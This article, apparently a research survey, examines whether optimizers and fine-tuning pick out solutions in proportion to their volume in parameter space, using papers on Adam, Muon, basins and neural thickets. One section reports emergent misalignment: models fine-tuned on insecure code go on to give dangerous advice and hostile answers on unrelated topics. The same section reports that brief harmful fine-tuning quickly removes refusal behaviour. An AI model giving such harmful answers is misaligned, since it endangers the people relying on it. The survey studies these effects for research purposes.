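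With the more realistic kind of noise, Adam's scaling brings the spread closer to the posterior than plain SGD does, and the stronger scaling in the last row matches the posterior. The stronger scaling divides the gradient by the curvature, as natural gradient descent does when curvature measures how quickly the predictions change. Rescaling the gradient can therefore correct a distortion in SGD's spread within a single region. Scherlis and Belrose could still be right about the choice between regions, but their claim does not follow from the rescaling alone.

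Adam can also miss the minimum of the loss. In *Adam symmetry theorem*, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026) studied the problem of finding the point with the smallest average squared distance to random data that take two values. If the data are 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, that point is 0.1. SGD converges to it when the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. Adam converges to it at every batch size only if the data are symmetrically distributed, and these data are not. The error is probably minor in language models, because a second theorem bounds it by a term inversely proportional to the batch size, and pretraining batches are very large.

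### Which features each optimizer learns

If the natural-gradient argument is right, Adam's solutions should be less simple than SGD's. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found such a difference in *The Rich and the Simple*. They began with points in a plane, where one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent. They proved that, in a two-layer network with fixed output weights, gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses only the horizontal coordinate, while Adam without its running averages learns a bent one. In a network with 1,000 hidden units trained on 5,000 points, ordinary Adam beat gradient descent by 0.32 percentage points of test accuracy at a similar training loss.

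The differences were much larger on tasks that offered an easy clue which later stopped working:

- One task was to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. A coloured patch in the corner gave away the answer during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test.
- Another showed a car or a truck below a handwritten 0 or 1. The digit had a 95% correlation with the correct label, so a network could do well in training by ignoring the vehicle. The score is the accuracy on the worst-performing combination of digit and vehicle.
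- A third used strings of 50 bits. A complicated function of eight bits determined the label, and one other bit had a correlation of 0.9 with it.

| Task | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped patch colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| Car or truck | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Car or truck, after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Bit strings | 89.6% | 97.9% |

On the patch task, a linear model agreed with the SGD network on 95.5% of test images and with the Adam network on 84%, so the SGD network had learned something closer to a linear rule. Vasudeva and colleagues note that a preference for simple solutions can help when the test data resemble the training data, and they do not conclude that Adam is better in general.

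Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found a similar loss of simplicity with Muon, but its consequences were worse. Their theory uses a simplified Muon without momentum. In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, and pauses at a nearly flat point of the loss before each one. Simplified Muon avoids these pauses by learning all the patterns at the same rate. In a simplified attention layer, gradient descent also learns one attention head at a time, while simplified Muon learns them all together.

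This speeds up training, but a network that learns everything at once can miss structure that its tasks share. In one experiment, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven encodings and had to produce the same four vectors through any of seven output layers. The researchers trained it on only 14 of the 49 combinations of encoding and output layer, using either SGD or simplified Muon. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD version also gave correct answers for the other 35 combinations, while the Muon version did well only on the 14 used in training.

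They then trained two-layer transformers with two attention heads per layer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With SGD, the transformer did nearly as well on the unseen step of −2 as on the step of 2, but with full Muon it did poorly.

Neither SGD nor Muon was consistently better at ignoring misleading clues. In a convolutional network that could use either a handwritten digit or the position of a single lit pixel, SGD relied on whichever was more prominent. When the pixel was dim, SGD learned the digit and did better than Muon on images without the pixel, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough. The advantage that Vasudeva and colleagues found for Adam may therefore depend on how prominent the misleading clue is.

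All these results agree with Scherlis and Belrose that changing the optimizer can make solutions less simple. But none of the experiments measured volume, and SGD's preference for simple solutions may not come from volume. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first because of the path it takes from small starting weights. In the matrix problem that Alexander and colleagues studied, gradient descent recovered low-rank matrices, while random sampling in very wide networks did not favour them. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment with seven encodings, the shared layer had a rank of about four under SGD and a much higher effective rank (roughly, the number of patterns that contribute appreciably to a matrix) under simplified Muon. Without the preference for low rank, Muon could in some cases end up closer to volume sampling than SGD does.

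### Different answers from the same perfect score

The choice of optimizer can matter even when every method fits the training data perfectly. Suppose a model with weights a and b outputs ax + by for the input (x, y) and predicts yes when the output is positive. Its only training example is (3, 1), labelled yes. Gradient descent keeps increasing the weights in the direction (3, 1), so they approach the ratio 3 to 1. Adam increases both at nearly the same rate, so they approach the ratio 1 to 1. On a new input of (1, −2), the output is a − 2b, which ends up positive with gradient descent and negative with Adam.

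Guess and check predicts yes for the new input on some runs and no on others. If the prior treats all directions equally, about 55% of the weight settings that fit the example predict yes and 45% predict no. Adam and Muon each give the same answer every time, but they give opposite answers.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves a version of this for a much wider class of models. A classifier's margin is its output for the correct class on its least certain training example, after dividing the weights by some measure of their size. Gradient descent tends to increase the margin that uses the square root of the sum of squared weights as this measure. Adam tends to increase the margin that uses the largest single weight, and Muon the margin that uses the largest singular value in any weight matrix.

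The proof assumes a smooth network whose output scales as a power of the weights, a falling learning rate, and weights that settle into a fixed direction as the network fits every training example. That direction satisfies the conditions for a local optimum, but it may not be the best direction overall.

To test the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell odd digits from even ones in 2,048 MNIST images, using ten random seeds and training until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent and Muon each achieved the largest margin by its own measure. Adam and a simpler method that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient achieved the largest margins by the measure based on the largest weight.

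A language model never reaches this regime in pretraining, because its loss has a floor well above zero. A result by Xie and Li, which Gronich and Vardi cite, may be more relevant because it does not depend on the loss approaching zero. It concerns AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. Under some assumptions, if AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the conditions for minimizing the loss with a cap on the size of the largest weight. The cap could exclude parts of parameter space to which a Gaussian prior gives some probability.

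### Can an optimizer select for a property?

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer limits which of them training can reach. They want researchers to design optimizers for the kind of solution that results as well as for speed.

One of their examples multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's own size. If the power is 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as fast as a weight of 1. Small weights then tend to stay near zero, and training produces networks in which many weights can be deleted with little effect on performance. The architecture and the starting distribution need not change, so each region can keep the same volume while training ends up in a different region.

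Pascanu and colleagues point out that rewriting the model in new variables and using ordinary gradient descent on those would have the same effect. If we translate the starting distribution into the new variables, the probability of every region stays the same, but gradient descent takes a different path. Volume alone therefore can't determine where plain gradient descent ends, which is awkward for the volume hypothesis even without Adam or Muon.

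Their own experiment also goes against a simple ranking of optimizers by how far they depart from SGD. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of MNIST in sequence, using SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, which rescales gradients using relations between weights as well as the size of each weight's gradient. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their internal representations had a lower effective rank than those of networks trained with SGD or AdamW. Without its running averages, Shampoo makes the same update as simplified Muon, which produced a higher rank than SGD in the experiment with seven encodings. The two studies measured rank in different places and on different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they give no general rule for which optimizers produce simpler networks.

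### Comparing AdamW with volume sampling in a transformer

A more direct test is to sample a transformer's solutions in proportion to their volume and compare them with trained ones. Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for modular arithmetic in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*. According to *The Grokked Illusion*, a follow-up by an overlapping group, they found that solutions typical by volume had a particularly clear advantage in generalization on this task. The follow-up examines whether any difference remains once both kinds of network have learned the task perfectly.

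The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with about 215,000 weights on 2,244 examples of addition modulo 67, about half of all possible pairs. They fixed the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) at 30. They obtained one network with AdamW, which took 120 epochs, and another with a version of Wang–Landau sampling for continuous weights, which took 120 million epochs. Both networks scored 100% on the unseen pairs.

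Next, they trained both networks with AdamW to memorize 500 new examples while continuing to train on the original ones. They used ten random seeds for each type of new example. The table gives the approximate accuracy on unseen pairs from the original task after the networks memorized the new data.

| New examples | Network found by AdamW | Network sampled by volume |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 75% | 95% |
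| x² + y modulo 37 | 84% | Over 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | 97% | 100% |

The weights also differed greatly. The matrix that computes attention queries had an effective rank of 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the sampled one. The two large matrices after the attention layer had effective ranks of 48.1 and 33.7 in the AdamW network, and 116.1 and 116.6 in the sampled one. The researchers suggest that the sampled network spreads its knowledge over more directions and sits in a larger region, so its weights can move further before the network loses the original skill.

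This is the best evidence here that AdamW does not favour solutions in proportion to volume, but it has two large weaknesses. All ten seeds started from the same two networks, so chance differences between those networks could account for some of the result. The training losses were also different, about 0.37 for the sampled network and 0.14 for the AdamW network, while the volume hypothesis is about solutions with equal loss. The lower loss could therefore explain some of the difference in effective rank.

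The two networks gave the same answers to every problem in the original task, so AdamW and volume sampling agreed perfectly when compared only on test labels, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiments. The hypothesis could therefore hold for a network's outputs on a given set of inputs but fail for how its weights produce them. How the weights produce the outputs also matters for language models, because developers keep training them after pretraining, and two models that behave identically at first may then change in different ways.

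### Optimizers in current language models

Developers now train nearly all large language models with Adam, AdamW or Muon, according to Gronich and Vardi. Dereich and colleagues list GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 among the models trained with Adam or an extension of it. Dragutinović and colleagues name DeepSeek-V4 and nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source chatbot, as models trained with Muon. Developers often use Muon only for weight matrices and Adam for the other parameters, so a single model can combine the biases of both.

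None of these studies compared Muon with volume sampling at any size, and the AdamW comparison used a transformer about a millionth the size of a model with 200 billion weights. *The Grokked Illusion* leaves open whether its results hold for language models. Dragutinović and colleagues leave open how Muon behaves at larger scale, and cite concurrent work by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorized more than those trained with Adam or SGD.

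Dragutinović and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain SGD, the obvious baseline, because training becomes unstable. It is easier to train the same language model with both Adam and Muon and compare the results at equal loss. If the two tended to produce different kinds of solution from the same distribution of starting weights, at least one of them would not be favouring solutions in proportion to volume, but the comparison could not show which.

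## What happens when training starts from pretrained weights?

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a language model on a smaller set of instructions, conversations or problems. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones.

This changes what "volume" has to mean, because the prior can no longer be the distribution of random starting weights. Every fine-tuning run starts from the same point θ₀, so the obvious substitute is a distribution centred there:

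p(w) ∝ e^(−‖w − θ₀‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖w − θ₀‖ is the straight-line distance from the pretrained weights and σ is the typical change in each weight. A solution's volume is then its share of this neighbourhood, and volume far from θ₀ hardly counts.

For example, a model might have one weight, which pretraining has set to 0. Solution A covers the values from 1 to 1.1, and solution B covers those from 10 to 20. Under a uniform prior from −50 to 50, B has 100 times the volume of A. Under the neighbourhood prior, a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weight, A has a probability of about 2% and B of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ when σ = 1. When σ = 5, B is about three times as likely as A. The distribution of random starting weights is part of the pretraining procedure, but nothing in fine-tuning fixes σ, so researchers have to choose it, and their choice can determine which solution has more volume.

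Fine-tuning also removes the random starts that Mingard and colleagues rely on to explain why SGD agrees with random sampling. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so runs differ only in the order of the data and any newly added weights. If those differences had little effect, fine-tuning would reach the same kind of solution every time, while random sampling near those weights could still give a mixture. The volume hypothesis could therefore fail for fine-tuning even if it holds for pretraining.

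### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Chen, Wei and colleagues measured these distances in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), mostly for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights.

| Models compared | Distance between their weights |
|---|---|
| Chat model before and after brief training on harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Chat model before and after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with a low learning rate | 0.25 |
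| The same with a higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Pretrained model and its chat version | 25.98 |
| Chat model and its long-context version | 152.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version trained on DeepSeek's outputs | 358.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 |

Adding independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 to each of the model's seven billion weights moves it a distance of σ√d, or about 84, where d is the number of weights. That is more than three times the distance between the pretrained model and its chat version.

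Along any one direction chosen in advance, however, the same noise typically moves the model by only 0.001. The second Alpaca run moved 3.14 in a single direction, which is 3,140 standard deviations. A random draw has about an e^(−4,900,000) chance of going that far in that direction. Guess and check would never find this particular solution, although it is much closer to the pretrained weights than a typical draw is. Guess and check might still find the same behaviour if many other directions produced it.

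### How many directions matter

Random guessing has a better chance if a task depends on only a few directions. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, collect evidence that this is often the case. Aghajanyan and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning often succeeds inside a small random subspace. In such a test, the weights are

w = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random matrix and training adjusts only the short list of numbers z. The smallest z that works is called the intrinsic dimension of the task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune cheaply, relies on a similar fact: it freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small low-rank correction to each. Morris and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model could learn mathematical reasoning tasks through updates to only 13 parameters.

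Suppose a task depends on k directions, and a perturbation helps if it has the right sign in all of them. A random draw then succeeds with probability 2^(−k), however many weights the model has. That is one draw in 8,192 for k = 13 and about one in 10³⁰ for k = 100. Real tasks probably need more than the right signs, so the true odds are lower, but the calculation shows how guessing could work in a space with billions of dimensions when k is small.

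A low intrinsic dimension doesn't favour the volume hypothesis over its rivals, though. If few directions matter, gradient descent also finds a solution easily, and that solution may differ from the one random draws usually find.

### Capability basins

Chen and colleagues moved each model's weights along a random Gaussian direction and tested the model at each step. They used chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model of similar size, and measured general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests. The scores stayed nearly constant up to some distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score remained at 84% until the typical change per weight exceeded 0.0015. The programming score started at 88%, was still 80% at 0.003, and had reached zero by 0.006.

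They call each of these plateaus a basin. A basin in this sense is similar to a low-loss region, except that the "loss" is the share of test questions the model gets wrong. The choice of measure affects the basin's shape. When the researchers scored the same model by the probability it gave to correct text, performance declined smoothly, with no plateau. A model can become less confident in the right answer before it starts giving a wrong one.

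Models on the plateau can word their answers differently and still behave the same way. Chen and colleagues asked slightly perturbed versions of Qwen2.5-7B to plan a break-in to a government database, and had each version always choose the most probable next token. All of them refused, though in different words.

Basins grew with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion weights) had hardly any plateau, while the largest (32 billion) had one nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. The volume hypothesis is about how rival solutions compare within one parameter space, so this growth is not in itself evidence for it. A larger model could have wide basins around both its good and its bad solutions.

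In another experiment, they compared two training methods within one parameter space. They pretrained a GPT-2-sized model with 127 million weights in the usual way with AdamW, and again with random noise added to the weights at each step, which rewards solutions that tolerate noise. The final loss was 3.05 for the usual run and 3.11 for the noisy one. After a random perturbation of 0.02 per weight, the losses rose to 3.68 and 3.19. So there was a much wider region at almost the same loss, and ordinary training did not end there.

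The free-energy formula suggests that a posterior sampler might not have ended at the second model either. That model tolerates perturbations about twice as large before its loss reaches 3.5. Doubling a region's radius in all 127 million directions multiplies its volume by 2 to the power of 127 million, an advantage of about 9 × 10⁷ nats. But over the roughly 20 billion training tokens, a loss difference of 0.06 adds up to 1.2 × 10⁹ nats, more than ten times as much. The comparison is rough because the formula depends on volume at a far smaller loss tolerance than 3.5.

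### Random directions and training directions

Fine-tuning can still do damage when the basin is wide in random directions. Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction and found that a tiny step along it destroyed every ability they tested. The directions of fine-tuning runs fell between these extremes. Training on data similar to the original gave a landscape like the one in random directions, while training on Alpaca gave a narrower basin. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction of brief training on harmful requests, while the other scores held up.

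They take a perturbation of 0.003 per weight as the basin's size, or a distance of about 251 in Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the fine-tuned models in the table lie within that distance of their starting points, but the one trained on DeepSeek's outputs does not. Distance alone is a poor guide, however, because the direction that quickly removes safety comes from a run that moved the weights by less than 0.1.

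A theorem in the paper makes the gap between random and chosen directions precise. Let p be a model's average score, between 0 and 1, when Gaussian noise of size σ is added to its weights. After any fine-tuning that moves the weights a distance r, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee falls to 50% at a distance of only 0.0038. So a model can behave safely in 90% of its neighbourhood by volume, and the theorem still allows an optimizer to reach unsafe behaviour by moving less than a ten-thousandth of the basin's radius. Whether the optimizer does so depends on the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and volume does not determine that gradient.

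### Guess and check near a pretrained model

Chen and colleagues asked how much random noise a model can tolerate. Gan and Isola asked how often noise makes it better. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m],

where s is the score on a task, m is the required improvement, and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each weight. For these measurements, they used σ = 0.001 and chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

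Density, the share of 500 perturbed models that matched or beat the original, rose with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it was 0% for the smallest model and 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Density also rose with model size when perturbed models had to beat the original by stricter margins, including five percentage points.

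Gan and Isola scored 500 of the perturbed models on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that the models were specialists, since a perturbation that helped with one task often hurt another. They measured this specialisation as one minus the average correlation between tasks, which is near 0 when the same perturbations do well at everything and near 1 when success at one task is unrelated to success at another. The value rose with model size. They call a neighbourhood full of such specialists a thicket.

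They then used the thicket for a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make N random perturbations of the model, usually 5,000, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each perturbed model on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best K, usually 50.
4. On each new question, let these models vote and return the most common answer.

RandOpt uses no gradients, yet it mostly matched or beat the standard reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO given the same training computation. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%, while PPO and GRPO left it at about 10%. On OLMo-3-7B, it reached 85.0%, against about 69% for both. The comparison gives RandOpt an advantage because it answers each question 50 times, while the other methods answer once.

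RandOpt depends on pretraining and scored close to zero on untrained networks of every size. Guess and check from random initialization already works poorly on a few dozen images, and it remains impractical for a language model. Even with pretraining, RandOpt failed to improve GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion weights, and gave only small gains on Countdown for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The gains became large at about 1.5 billion weights.

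A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests why pretraining helps. They trained a simple network to continue curves such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, then perturbed it 1,000 times and looked for versions that continued a straight line well. Without pretraining, small perturbations barely changed the output. After pretraining on several types of curve, the perturbed networks continued the line in different ways, some of them correct. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already so close to perfect that perturbations couldn't improve it. The variety of nearby solutions thus depended on the variety of the pretraining data. If language models work the same way, much of the neighbourhood prior comes from the pretraining text, whereas the simplicity bias in random networks comes from the architecture and the initial distribution of weights.

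### Better reasoning or better formatting?

The GSM8K prompt asks for the final answer after a particular marker, and a strict checker rejects correct answers that appear elsewhere. Gan and Isola separated improvements in formatting from improvements in the answers themselves, using 3,000 perturbations of Qwen2.5-3B and a vote among 50 of them. The vote got 86.7% of the 1,319 test problems right. It fixed the formatting of the original model's correct answer on 19.0% of all problems, and replaced a wrong answer with the right one on another 12.3%. It also failed on 0.7% of the problems that the original model had answered correctly.

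These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker, compared with 79.8% in the main results, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how answers are marked. Much of GRPO's improvement also came from formatting.

Noise may correct format errors especially easily, since slightly changing the probability of a few tokens can be enough. High solution density on a benchmark therefore doesn't require many nearby models that reason differently. Even the 12.3% is ambiguous, because it comes from comparing a vote of 50 models with one answer from the original. Voting can correct a reasoning error when the original model often finds the right answer but misses it on one attempt.

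### The same gains from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains and then removed the weight perturbations one part at a time. On Countdown, perturbing only one of OLMo-3-7B's layers recovered much of the gain, and perturbing a single component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of it.

Finally, Dufour and colleagues left all the weights unchanged. They drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added these numbers to the model's logits, the scores that determine how probable each possible next token is. Each member of the ensemble had its own set of numbers, which stayed fixed for every word and every question. For example, one member's numbers might slightly raise the score of "so" relative to "therefore". The selection and voting steps were the same as in RandOpt.

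On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. Full weight perturbation reached 74.7% with the same number of members and 80.7% with five times as many. Those experiments allowed longer answers than the original study did. The table gives OLMo-3-7B's results with Gan and Isola's own code and settings, including 5,000 perturbations. The last column shows results for a simple vote over 50 random answers from the unmodified model, with no selection.

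| Task | Original model | Perturbed weights | Perturbed logits | Vote without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

Across four models and seven tasks, perturbed weights and perturbed logits were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases. Perturbed logits were better in three and worse in three.

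The most damaging comparison is perhaps the vote without perturbation, which reaches 92% on Countdown with a suitable amount of randomness in the sampling. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for such a vote with the same model, which made RandOpt's 85.0% seem to come from something in the weights. Selection still helps weaker models, whose random answers are wrong too often for a vote to produce the right one.

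Dufour and colleagues also explain why the location of the noise matters so little. For small perturbations,

ℓ(θ₀ + σε) ≈ ℓ(θ₀) + σJε,

where ℓ is the list of logits, ε is now noise with a standard deviation of 1, and J contains the rate at which each logit changes with each weight. Noise anywhere in the network thus reaches the output mainly as a shift in the logits. At σ = 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which the noise changed the model's preferred next token. At σ = 0.004, it predicted only 47.2%, so it applies only very close to the pretrained weights.

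### How good are the individual models?

The volume hypothesis is about single weight settings, but a vote among models can be much more accurate than any one of them. If 50 models each solve 11% of the problems, a problem gets five or six correct votes on average. That can be enough for the correct answer to win if the models solve different problems and their wrong answers rarely coincide.

Dufour and colleagues tested the individual members on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B. The best one beat the original model by 11 points on the examples used for selection but by only 2.4 points on new examples, so most of its apparent gain was luck. If chance alone made scores on 200 examples vary with a standard deviation of three points, the best of a few thousand equally good models would score about ten points above average. On 200 new examples, the selected members averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen perturbations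 averaged 69.4%, and the original model scored 67.7%.

The selected perturbations were also no more similar in direction to each other than random ones were. Dufour and colleagues take this and the weak results on new examples as a sign that there is no coherent region of experts, but they do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights.

Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, found that the best perturbations share some structure. They point out that comparing pairs of directions can't show this, because random directions in billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular whether or not they improve the model. They instead randomly split the 50 best perturbations into two halves and compared the main directions of variation in each half. These overlapped more than expected by chance in all 25 combinations of model and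 task, but the average direction was reproducible in only 10.

They then combined the perturbations into one model by averaging those that scored well, giving more weight to those that agree with the average. The method accepts the result only if it also helps on held-out examples, and can then repeat the search around the new weights. The table compares the combined model with RandOpt's best single perturbation and its vote of 50.

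| Model and task | Original | Best single perturbation | Combined model | Vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.7% | 9.1% | 26.2% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 64.8% | 74.4% | 78.9% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8% | 10.7% | 42.3% | 63.6% |

Over all 25 combinations, the combined model beat the original by 8.1 points on average. Voting can't explain this, because the combined model answers each question once. Better weight settings therefore exist near the original, and the scores of random perturbations contain enough information to find them. But these settings came from averaging and repeated search, and Llama's best single perturbation was no better than the original on Countdown. The combined model is therefore evidence that good solutions are reachable, but it provides little evidence of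 how much of the neighbourhood they fill.

### What the density measurements establish

The rebuttal does not overturn Gan and Isola's density measurements. RandOpt's success is no longer good evidence for a thicket of experts, but density is measured separately, as the share of perturbations that match or beat the original model. Dufour and colleagues did not repeat that measurement across model sizes, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion weights, while the density measurements go up to 32 billion. Some of their results even agree with a high density. For several types of weight matrix in the first layer of OLMo-3-7B, perturbing a single matrix produced models that did better than the original on the selection examples between 92% and 98% of the time.

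The meaning of the density is less clear. If a perturbation has no real effect on ability, small random changes in the answers will still raise the score about half the time, and the 64% share at a margin of zero is not far above that. The noise level of 0.001 also lies inside the plateau that Chen and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score. Much of the rise from 0% to 64% could therefore reflect the same widening of basins, since noise that badly damages a small model barely affects a large one. Chance less easily explains the rise at a margin of five points, but that rise could still come from formatting.

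The formula assumes independent noise, but Gan and Isola report that their code used the same noise for all weight matrices of the same shape. With independent noise, RandOpt's accuracy in one test was 55.6% instead of 54.0%. The error seems to matter little for RandOpt, but the test did not measure its effect on the densities.

Both papers compare only accuracy, and neither tests whether fine-tuning reaches each kind of solution as often as random perturbation does. Solution density involves no optimizer, so it resembles Pakman and colleagues' version of the volume hypothesis, which concerns only what fills the parameter space. To test the version about training, someone would have to fine-tune a model many times, sort the resulting solutions by kind, and compare how often each kind appears with how often it appears among random perturbations that fit the same data equally well.

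### Why does narrow training cause general misalignment?

Sometimes fine-tuning can reach two kinds of solution, and the difference between them matters for safety. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on programming tasks whose answers contained hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave dangerous advice and hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model that wrote insecure code and otherwise stayed the same would also have fit the training data, so the volume hypothesis would predict that the broadly misaligned solution takes up more of the neighbourhood of the starting weights.

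The effect does not need many trainable weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues that produced it in models of several families and sizes, even with a single rank-one LoRA adapter, the smallest kind.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, by the same group, investigates why training tends to produce the general solution. To get a narrow solution for comparison, the researchers penalised changes to the model's behaviour outside the topic of the harmful data. The penalty was based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' predictions differ. It produced models that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere, so training can reach a narrow solution. Without the penalty, training tended towards the general solution, which reached a lower loss than the narrow one for a given size of weight change and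 lost less performance when the researchers perturbed it.

These measurements come closer to a comparison of volumes than anything in the work on thickets. Under the neighbourhood prior, the log posterior probability of the region around a solution is roughly

−nL − ‖Δ‖²/2σ² + log v,

plus a constant that is the same for all solutions. Here n is the number of training tokens, L is the loss per token, ‖Δ‖ is the distance from the pretrained weights, and v is the geometric volume of the surrounding region in which the loss stays low. Soligo, Turner and colleagues measured something related to each term, and all three favour the general solution.

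These measurements still don't give a volume. Suppose an adapter has 1,000 weights, σ is 0.1, and the general and narrow solutions lie at distances of 1 and 2. At equal loss, the distance term favours the general solution by 150 nats. Making the narrow region 10% wider in every direction would add only 95 nats, but making it 20% wider would add 182, enough to outweigh the distance term. Testing robustness along some directions may rank the widths correctly, but estimating volume requires the width across all directions and a value for σ. The total volume for each kind of solution also includes any other regions of that kind. The penalty produced particular narrow solutions, and others could be larger, just as a poisoned image network may not represent all bad solutions.

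Another difficulty is that the general solution has lower loss, so an optimizer that simply lowers the loss could be more likely to reach it whatever its volume. The distance term has a similar problem, because gradient descent starts at θ₀ and would tend to stop at nearby solutions even if volume had no influence.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task to push training towards other solutions. No strong run had clearly better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that narrow solutions are hard to reach, but all the runs started from the same weights and followed gradients, so they may have missed regions that random sampling would find. The original model's activity on a test question also predicted how misaligned the answer would be after the harmful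 training. Pretraining therefore seems to determine much of how the harmful training generalizes, as one would expect if the pretrained model acts as the prior.

Chen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of emergent misalignment. They moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along the loss gradient for insecure code and, separately, along the one for secure code. General knowledge survived equally well in both directions, but safety disappeared much sooner in the insecure-code direction. This explains how a model can become unsafe and stay capable, but not the preference for the general solution, because the experiment did not include a narrow solution.

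The effect may be less stable than these explanations assume. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but that much of this came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. An irrelevant feature of the data can thus change which solution training reaches, so comparing general and narrow solutions requires training sets that match in such features.

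The boundary between the two kinds is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially when the same outputs are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Measuring the volume of generally misaligned models would first require deciding which models count, and that decision could affect the measured volume as much as the geometry does.

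## How much volume does a trained language model occupy?

Small random changes to a pretrained language model's weights usually leave it working, but weights drawn from the initialization distribution almost never produce a working model. Drawing random weights until a network fits the data is already impractical for all but tiny sets of images, and it is harder for text. If random networks gave each of 50,000 possible tokens the same probability, finding one that generates the right 100 tokens would take about 10⁴⁷⁰ draws.

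Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and estimate how much of the surrounding parameter space is made up of networks that behave almost identically to it. The network's local volume is the probability that a random draw from the initialization distribution would land in that region.

### Measuring outward from a trained network

The neighbourhood contains networks whose predictions differ from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence, averaged over a set of test inputs. For example, the KL divergence is about 0.01 nats if the trained network gives two outcomes 50% each and a changed network gives 57% and 43%.

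A threshold on KL divergence is more suitable than one on loss, because two networks can have the same loss and make different predictions. KL divergence can also be computed without correct answers. It is zero at the trained network by definition, so the method works on half-trained networks, which are far from a minimum of the loss.

There is one more condition. A network belongs to the neighbourhood only if every point on the straight line between it and the trained network also stays under the cutoff. Mathematicians call such a shape a star domain. It can have long spikes, but it has no hidden corners, so the distance to the edge in each direction describes it completely. The estimate then takes four steps:

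1. Pick a random direction u in parameter space.
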